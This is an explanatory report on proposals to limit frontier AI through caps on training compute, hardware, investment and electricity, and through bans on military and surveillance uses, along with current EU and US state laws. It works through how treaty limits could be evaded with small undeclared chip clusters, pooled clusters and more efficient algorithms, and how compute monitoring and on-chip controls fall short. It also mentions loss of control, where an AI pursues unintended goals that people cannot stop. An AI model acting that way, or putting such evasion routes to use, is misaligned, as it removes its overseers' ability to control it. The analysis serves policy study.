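# Restricting frontier AI through limits on computing, investment, electricity, and military and surveillance use

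## What do these proposals restrict, and why these things?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, together with the work of building it. Some proposals to restrict it limit the computing power (compute), money and electricity that developers need to build a model. Others limit how people may use AI once it exists, especially in warfare and surveillance. Some supporters fear human extinction, others worry about their electricity bills, and others want no machine to decide whom to kill. How much a restriction would cover depends on what it measures, and the units are easy to confuse.

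### From money to compute

Developers train a model by running software that works through a huge body of text or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. The amount of computing this takes is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, gives a figure of about 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, for a recent frontier training run. If everyone on Earth did one of these operations each second, they would need about 400 million years to finish.

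Inference means running the finished model to produce answers or actions. A chatbot's reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP, so one training run uses about as much compute as a trillion replies. With a billion people using chatbots, though, inference still takes a lot of compute in total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development. Final training runs take the smaller share of research and development compute, because companies use many times more compute on experiments and on models they never release. A rule that covered only final training runs would therefore leave most of a developer's computing unrestricted.

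FLOP measures the total number of operations in a computation, while FLOP/s measures how many operations hardware performs per second. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's GPT-4 was probably trained on about 25,000 chips with a combined speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At full speed, those chips would need about five months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, would need about 14 hours at its planned 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Real runs take longer because chips do not sustain their peak speed and a company rarely gives a whole site to one job. A limit on total FLOP would treat the two sites alike, but a limit on FLOP/s could stop Abilene while still allowing the older cluster to complete the same run more slowly.

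Chips also differ in performance, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the conversion uses peak rates, it doesn't capture how a chip's actual usefulness varies with the task.

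The power that chips draw is measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One GW is 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site's "IT power" is the power its computers draw. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to this, so a limit in megawatts has to specify whether it applies to IT power or to the site's total power.

All of this takes money. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical 1 GW AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Epoch AI's underlying model implies an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion a year, or about 7% of the full annual cost when the price of chips and buildings is spread over their working lives. A developer can therefore tolerate high electricity prices much more easily than being denied electricity.

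These measures grow at different rates. OpenAI's power capacity grew roughly ninefold, from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, while its compute grew 17-fold, because each new generation of chips does more computing per watt. Abilene already holds more compute than Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana (1.02 million H100-equivalents against 0.82 million), and uses about a fifth less power. A cap fixed in megawatts would permit more compute every year, and so would a cap fixed in dollars as computing gets cheaper.

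### Why compute is the favoured target

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest early case for governing AI through its hardware. Nineteen researchers at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes wrote it. They argue that a developer needs data, algorithms, talent and compute, and that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other three.

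Outsiders can detect large computing clusters. In 2024 a frontier cluster meant tens of thousands of chips and tens of megawatts. In late November 2026 the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, drew 1,246 MW of IT power. The cooling equipment for a site like this has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how a research group with no legal powers finds and measures sites from news, imagery, permits and company disclosures. Sastry and colleagues concede that satellites cannot show what work is going on inside, and that a determined builder might hide chips underground or in another industrial plant. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) suggest a partial remedy based on what data-centre operators already know, which is how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and with how much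 internet traffic. Inference for the public needs constant traffic, while training mostly reads data stored on site, so the traffic pattern gives a clue to which one a customer is running without anyone opening the customer's files.

The owner of computer chips can control who uses them, because a chip being used for one job cannot do another and the owner can disconnect a user. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to restrict because they can be copied almost effortlessly. For example, the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

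Compute is countable, too, in chips, operations per second and memory, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of a researcher's talent.

Finally, the supply chain is concentrated in a few firms. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and in 2020 Taiwan's TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced types. Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Nvidia's dominance has since weakened somewhat, as Google and Amazon now fill large sites with chips of their own design.

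Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and rate no other input "high" on any of them. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but newer figures support the one for concentration. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that 86 sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. The database has since grown to 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. The five largest (Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Abilene, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta) are all in the United States and account for more than a quarter of that power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

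Anyone drafting a law to limit compute faces two complications. First, developers often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. Rules for that data centre would bind Anthropic if they took the form of a licence for developers, but SpaceXAI if they were a duty on data-centre owners. Second, much AI compute has little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Some of the rest is used to rank advertisements and recommend videos, and a limit on all AI compute would restrict those uses too.

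### Reporting duties, licences, caps and bans

Suppose a company plans a training run of record size. A reporting duty requires it to tell the authorities, but it can proceed without their approval. A licensing rule requires it to get permission first, and the authorities can refuse, attach conditions, or withdraw permission later. A cap prohibits everyone from exceeding a set limit, however careful they are. A moratorium stops everyone until a set date or until stated conditions are met, and a ban stops everyone with no planned end.

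A threshold is the number at which a rule begins to apply. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order (since revoked) and the EU's AI Act both set thresholds for training compute without capping it. The order required reports above 10²⁶ operations, and the Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵.

Officials can enforce a cap by measurement alone, but to run a licensing system they must also judge whether a particular project is safe enough. That is much harder, though it lets harmless projects go ahead. A cap could even be built into the hardware. Heim and colleagues describe chips that would form fast connections with only a small number of others, which would hamper large training runs without an inspector on site. No such chips existed when they wrote.

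Some proposals go beyond rules on training runs. PauseAI, a campaign group, points out that such rules leave the necessary hardware in circulation and so rely on its buyers to act responsibly. The top rung of its ladder of regulation therefore covers hardware and algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty to halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while letting people keep the AI they already have. In this report's terms that is a conditional moratorium, although it would become a ban if nobody could meet the condition.

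### Inputs, uses and the harms behind them

In most industries, regulation applies to the product. A seller may not market a car that fails its tests, and must pay damages if the car injures someone. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for regulating the inputs to AI. First, once a model exists, a copy runs on relatively little hardware, so a thief or anyone who downloads a released model can use it where no regulator is watching. Second, some harms can be large even when a model is used very little, since a single conversation could yield the design of a pathogen.

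The same reasoning applies most strongly to loss of control, the fear that an AI system will pursue goals its developers did not intend and that people will be unable to stop it. That could happen inside the company before any customer has used the model, so a rule about uses would come too late. Heim and colleagues accept that penalties after the event suit most of AI's problems, and they reserve advance controls for harm so large that no company could pay for it.

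Concentrated power is the harm most closely tied to money. Senator Bernie Sanders, a sponsor of a bill to pause data-centre construction, told the Senate that billionaires invest in AI and robotics because it will "increase their wealth and power exponentially", according to his office's page *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. But restrictions can also concentrate power. Heim and colleagues warn that central control over compute would invite abuse by officials and capture by the regulated companies.

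Limits on electricity are meant to protect household bills and the local environment. The evidence on bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which US states with growing demand tended to have lower average retail prices, possibly because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some observers blame the grid operator's forecasts instead. The evidence on air pollution is more direct, at least in Memphis, where nitrogen dioxide spiked in neighbourhoods near Colossus 1 after xAI (now SpaceXAI) installed gas turbines there.

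A limit on compute could easily miss systems used for mass monitoring or for killing without human judgement, so these call for restrictions on use. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human expert, but its training took less than 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of a frontier run today. A model that picks out targets or matches faces might need just as little compute. Campaigners therefore propose banning particular uses. The AI Now Institute's *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale* lists emotion detection, social scoring (ranking people by their behaviour), predictive policing and all military applications. Read literally, the last item forbids not only autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, but also software that schedules an army's lorries.

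Limits on inputs and limits on uses can overlap. AI Now Institute also proposes that data centres on US federal land be publicly owned and that research in them not serve weapons, predictive policing or immigration enforcement, so access to the data centres would depend on the use. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill instead responds to many harms by restricting one input, data centre construction. The findings in *AI Data Center Moratorium*, the text from his office, cite Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, Larry Ellison's prediction of constant recording of citizens, and a data centre in Louisiana the size of Manhattan. A pause in construction would bear directly on the last of these but would affect surveillance only indirectly, since existing data centres would keep running.

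### One campaigner's package

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?*, combines both kinds of restriction. Its writer had started two years earlier by looking for laws against dangerous model designs, but came to think that AI grows by drawing on data, work, uses and hardware. The post proposes a ban for each. Machines could not take in data from people, or from the spaces they are in, without their free consent. A machine could learn only one job, and only if the workers agreed. It could act where people live only if local humans had tested it and were steering it. It could have no more processing power than it needed for data that humans had selected for a defined purpose. The corresponding harms include fake posts, lost jobs, misuse across society and pollution.

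The package is based on a theory of coalitions. Artists suing over their data, unions bargaining over automation and environmental groups opposing data centres can each restrict something AI needs to grow, even if they disagree about extinction. This is plausible as politics, and the findings in the Sanders bill appeal to a similar range of people. As law, the package is very incomplete. It has no thresholds, enforcer or exceptions, and its ban on machines with more than one job would by itself outlaw every general-purpose model. This fits the post's stated aim of an indefinite pause.

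Most other proposals have one or two restrictions and a narrower aim. The restrictions in the last two rows of the table don't limit anything measurable, so an enforcer would have to judge conduct.

| Restriction | Unit measured | Main harm addressed | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP per training run | Loss of control | A national AI regulator, using reports from developers and cloud companies |
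| Hardware | H100-equivalents or FLOP/s | Loss of control | Export-control authorities; a chip registry |
| Investment | Dollars per company or project | Concentrated power | Financial and competition authorities |
| Electricity | Megawatts per site | Household bills, local pollution | Utility regulators and local planning authorities |
| Military use | None; whether a person decides on the attack | Killing without human judgement | Defence ministries; states under a treaty |
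| Surveillance use | None; purpose, consent and number of people watched | Mass monitoring | Data-protection authorities and courts |

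## How would a licence or a cap on training compute work?

The most detailed proposals combine a licence with a cap. Officials would examine medium-sized training runs one by one and ban the largest, but the proposed thresholds for the ban differ by a factor of a thousand.

### A training run under licence

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate committee for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included a licensing body, but Congress did not enact it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs, but not to get permission for them.

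In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield describes how a government could build reports of that kind into a licensing system. He takes the idea of matching scrutiny to training compute from Anderljung and colleagues (2023) and adds requirements in phases as models become more capable.

In the finished scheme, a developer first notifies the government that it plans a training run above a threshold, which Belfield puts at 10²⁶ FLOP. It then submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. This covers the abilities the developer expects the model to have, the risks that follow, and its plans for security and testing. Independent assessors comment on the safety case or do the assessment themselves.

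Officials also check whether the developer can protect the model from theft. RAND, a US research organisation, has defined five levels of security. A developer at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while the top levels are meant for attacks by states. According to Belfield, no company had reached even the third level in 2024, so a regulator who required it from the start would have had to refuse every applicant. Belfield therefore proposes tightening the requirement over time and having intelligence agencies help developers reach the top two levels.

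The regulator then allows the training run to start only if it is satisfied that the risk is low enough. Belfield compares this to the approval that governments already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

During an approved run, auditors receive anonymised reports of how the largest data centres are using their chips. They can also send cryptographic challenges to chips picked at random. A chip busy with an undeclared job may respond late, from which auditors can infer that it is in use, but not what for. Evaluators can test the model partway through training and again at the end, when the regulator makes a second decision, on whether to allow its release. The regulator can then demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data.

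Regulators could halt a training run that broke the rules and punish the developer and the data-centre owner according to how much each was at fault. Belfield's strongest sanction is to deny hardware to companies that refuse oversight, which could not lawfully accumulate enough chips for a frontier run.

Belfield expects the burden to be light, because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and each does so once or twice a year. Some critics object that licences would protect those same companies from competition. Belfield uses compute as the trigger because people often discover what a model can do only after training it. The regulator therefore has to judge a model that does not yet exist, which makes the decision to approve harder to defend than the burden. In practice, approval would depend on what officials can inspect beforehand, such as the developer's security, its test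 plans and the conditions under which it promises to stop.

Scher and colleagues think this isn't good enough. They argue that nobody, including a regulator, knows how to align a highly advanced AI with human values, so the only acceptable policy is a halt. Their objection is strong for a model far beyond anything yet built, but weaker for a run that resembles earlier ones whose results people have already tested. Scher and colleagues themselves propose a licence for runs of that size.

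### Where three authors would draw the line

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted one of the first treaties with a global compute cap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would set a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would have to prohibit both civilians and the military from developing, possessing or using any AI system above that threshold. From 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. The treaty would also ban human-level AI at any level of compute.

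Because the ban covers possession and use, it would have applied to models that people were already using. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Belfield's figure, 20 times the limit. Miotti explains why he uses compute, an imperfect proxy for capability, much more fully than he explains why he chose these two numbers. He wants to stop the frontier from advancing, and he expects both numbers to fall. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Belfield wants officials to monitor the frontier as it moves, so his threshold would rise to keep covering only the few largest training runs.

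Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most of their training with shorter 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Read literally, his definition would exclude most of a modern training run. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting all operations both as 16-bit equivalents and at whatever precision the developer used, then taking the higher total.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangers from powerful technology, would set the cap a thousand times higher than Miotti would. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes that developers report any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or runs faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Governments would forbid training above 10²⁷ FLOP and running above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Aguirre chose 10²⁷ FLOP because it was more than any existing system had used for training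 when he wrote in 2025, and he would adjust the cap as people learned more about how capability grows with compute.

Aguirre gives no such reason for the running cap, but a cluster at either speed limit would reach the matching training limit in about 116 days, performing 10²⁵ operations at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) or 10²⁷ operations at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. He limits running as well as training because the most capable systems use large amounts of compute for both.

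A cap also needs a rule for what to count. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* contain an unusually broad rule, which counts every computation that could have changed the model's output. If a developer trains a small model on text from a larger one, the larger model's training counts too. Fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, adds to the original total, so a developer could not avoid the cap by splitting one large run into several small ones. But models that developers try and discard do not count, so the cap would still miss most of the compute that companies use for experiments.

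The running cap is less clear. Under Aguirre's definition, the computation used by AI agents that pass work to one another should be added together, but not that used by two copies of a chatbot answering different customers, because neither copy affects the other's output. Yet his suggested shortcut for a model in steady use is to take the speed of the whole cluster, and by that measure a popular chatbot could break the cap just by having many users.

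Aguirre regards the caps as a backstop and would use liability and licences below them, both based on three properties of a system: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A company whose system was strong in all three would have to pay for any harm the system did, even if nobody could prove negligence, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Courts could order the company to stop dangerous work. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable. Aguirre favours starting with liability because legislators can clarify it quickly, whereas the EU needed about three and a half years to pass its AI Act and bring it into force.

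His licences would come in tiers. Developers would need no permission to train a system that is strong in only one property, such as a self-driving car. If a system is strong in two, the developer must register the training with a national authority, and get a safety case and independent audits approved before release. If it is strong in all three, the authority must approve a safety and security plan before training starts. This tier would include a model that could write software at an expert's level for hours without supervision and also do many other jobs. Any system above the compute caps falls into a final tier, which is prohibited until governments agree to lift the caps.

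The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a far lower cap. A draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, on site, and either country's inspectors can refuse. They check that the developer uses only techniques from an approved list. During the run, the treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. This is close to Belfield's licence, except that a rival government can veto the run.

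People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to retrain one. The technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving vehicles.

MIRI gives the fullest reasons for its numbers. Its researchers would prefer to limit what models can do, but they can't measure that until a model exists, when it might be too late. No one can say how much compute a superintelligence would require, either. Developers can use small experiments to predict how accurately a larger model will guess the next piece of text, but that accuracy is a poor guide to dangerous abilities, and the predictions assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI therefore sets its ban below the frontier as a precaution. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars and uses about a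 third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

The upper threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, is also set low to allow for delay. MIRI expects its treaty to take effect one to two years after the proposal, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty takes effect would produce a model that would have taken 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time of the proposal. The lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far been harmless.

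These are good reasons for caution, but they do not support 10²⁴ FLOP over other thresholds. If nobody knows where the danger begins, the same reasoning could justify 10²³. MIRI itself calls its choice a gamble. One reader of its explanation replied that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 can perform that many operations in about 27 hours, and no government could police computing on that scale.

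### What sixteen chips could do in secret

Inspectors cannot tell from outside a building how many FLOP have been used inside, so Scher and colleagues would also limit hardware. Any group of connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Owners of smaller groups would not have to declare them.

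A cheat who stayed just within the hardware limit would need a long time to break the training limit. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 16 chips would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and take about 18 days to complete a training run of 10²² operations. A run of the banned size, which is a hundred times larger, would take about five years. Scher and colleagues use assumptions more favourable to the cheat, with 8-bit operations at half the chip's peak speed, and get 7.3 days and two years.

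| Size of run | What the draft treaty requires | 16 H100s, 16-bit at 40% of peak | 16 H100s, 8-bit at 50% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring above this | 18 days | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | No retraining of existing models above this | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training above this | 5 years | 2 years |

The hardware limit therefore protects the ban much better than it protects the approval rule. Anyone with 16 undeclared chips could pass 10²² FLOP within weeks, and inspectors would need a tip-off to find out. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take years, and MIRI thinks such a long run might be discovered. The limit on retraining falls between the two and looks weak. A small group could download an open-weight model and reach that limit in 73 days, using only hardware it didn't have to declare.

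Someone could also evade the rules by pooling several small clusters. Ten of them, costing about $5 million at 2025 prices, would cut the time needed from two years to 73 days. The draft counts chips working together on a job as one cluster, wherever they are, so this would be illegal, but a government would still have to discover it. Hardware is also getting cheaper. Aguirre cites a historical fall of about 30% a year in the cost of a given level of performance. At that rate, 16 H100s' worth of computing would cost around $84,000 after five years, so many more people could own it.

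Better algorithms would undermine the arrangement even faster. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today with about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which 16 chips could perform in under three months. Scher and colleagues conclude that a cap has to come with a ban on research into more efficient training, including methods for training across scattered sites. They describe the ban as unfortunate but necessary, and it makes their proposal much more intrusive than a limit on chips alone.

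### Thresholds in law

No government has put a cap into law. The EU's AI Act lets developers train models of any size, but presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. MIRI's *Summary* of its treaty includes an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

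The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's explanation that developers allocate compute well before a large run, so the notice may be due before training ends. The European Commission's *Article 52*, updated to 27 July 2026 after the Digital Omnibus amendments, keeps the two-week rule. Developers can contest the classification, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), they must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may also cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

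Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information and access to a model, require the developer to reduce risks, and have the model withdrawn from the EU market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to settle problems through technical talks with developers. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect.

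The EU can thus withdraw a model, as a licensing scheme would allow, but does not require developers to get permission first. Withdrawal could work against harms that spread through sales and public use, but not against a loss of control inside the company that built the model.

The US threshold ended on 20 January 2025, when Executive Order 14148 revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Biden's order had covered large training runs, as well as computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with very fast internal connections. Belfield had planned to build his licensing system on the reporting duties in Biden's order, so a federal government that wanted to follow him would now have to recreate them. California still uses 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model, and its law reserves the heavier duties for companies with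 large revenues.

| Rule or proposal | Duties begin | Ban begins | Limit on running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | 10²⁶ FLOP | No fixed level; the regulator can refuse a run | Regulator can refuse release |
| Miotti | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | No use of models above the ban |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for retraining existing models | None for existing models |
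| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Commission can order withdrawal from the market |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations | None | None |

### Checking compliance

Governments still depend on developers to report their own compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent technical check on those reports in the EU, the United States or the UK. It rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits through hardware, on a scale from ready for use to speculative.

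Governments have to find chips before they can check what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents. Under the draft treaty, governments would have 120 days to locate and register every cluster above that size. They would use sales records, interviews with technicians and, if they suspected smuggling, police investigations.

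New chips are easier to follow, because few factories make them. The treaty's technical body would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving one. Ansari rates both a registry of individual chips and software that checks a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers as achievable in the near term. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 km of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

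Inspectors also need to know what the chips are computing. Software trained on usage data of the kind cloud companies already hold, such as power use and network traffic, has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The users in that test were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on users who are. Power meters can reveal a large cluster but cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

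Scher and colleagues suggest linking AI chips with slow cables, which would allow inference but make training impractical, because training requires chips to exchange far more data. Slow connections may not prevent training for long. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but the draft treaty's limits apply to small models too.

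The most precise checks would be inside the chips. A built-in meter could count operations and stop the chip when the owner's allowance ran out. One design would spread 10,000 tiny security circuits across each chip, each of which would need regular cryptographic permission to keep working. Together, the circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. A regulator could withdraw a licence by not renewing the permission. In another scheme, an unlicensed chip would slow to 1% of its normal speed.

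Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already have the hardware features needed for a first version of his plan, which is partly true. The H100 has counters that track its operations and a secure area that can confirm which software is running. But Ansari notes that engineers designed the counters to find faults and that owners can access them through the chip's control software. The secure area did not work across several chips at once when he wrote, and a frontier training run uses thousands. A government could probably use these features to check a company that wanted to comply, but they would be weak evidence of what a rival state was doing with chips in its physical possession.

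The techniques that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least ready. Ansari cites estimates that robust on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Another proposal would make large runs impossible without cryptographic approval from several governments, but Ansari rates it as speculative.

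Inspection needs no such breakthrough and is the draft treaty's fallback. If inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This makes a cap enforceable at large declared sites with present technology, but it would leave some hardware idle and put foreign officials inside private data centres. Scher and colleagues allow gentler checks at military and intelligence sites, and accept that other countries may think this unfair.

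Their draft provides for sanctions against a country that cheats or never joins and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Remote off-switches might make force unnecessary, but Ansari expects many governments to reject any system that lets a foreign power disable their computers.

Some governments are willing to start with a less demanding measure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed a call by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety. The United States opposes international regulation of AI, and without its consent no such body could inspect the American sites where much of the world's largest-scale training takes place.

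## Could governments limit AI investment, and would control become less concentrated?

As far as is known, nobody has formally proposed a cap on the size of AI investments. Officials could check compliance using the accounts companies already keep, whereas a cap on compute could require sending inspectors into data centres. Some existing US state laws use a company's costs or revenue to decide whether it must follow safety rules, but don't limit its spending. Other laws let officials block an investment because of who is making it or how it would affect competition.

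### Laws triggered by money

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which came close to becoming law, would have regulated AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a detailed safety plan. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

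Developers would have estimated the cost of training from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, whatever they actually paid. This would have prevented a company with its own chips from reporting an artificially low cost, but the bill's coverage would have depended on rental prices. For example, a training run of just over 10²⁶ operations needs about 69 million chip-hours on H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed. Its cost would exceed the bill's $100 million threshold only if an H100 rented for more than about $1.44 an hour. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, the price would have to exceed about $2.88.

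Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that it regulated models by size instead of risk, so it would have missed small models in dangerous settings and burdened large ones in harmless settings.

California enacted a milder law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. All three states apply the heavier duties only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

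New York's original RAISE Act was stricter. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments reduced the penalties and replaced a test based on compute with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says New York's definition of a frontier model also requires more than $100 million in compute costs,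 but the amended bill published by the New York State Senate defines it by the number of computing operations alone.

Illinois went further than the other two by requiring independent audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

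| Law | Status | Money test | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown capability and yearly audits; no release at unreasonable risk |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection |
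| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to New York's, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

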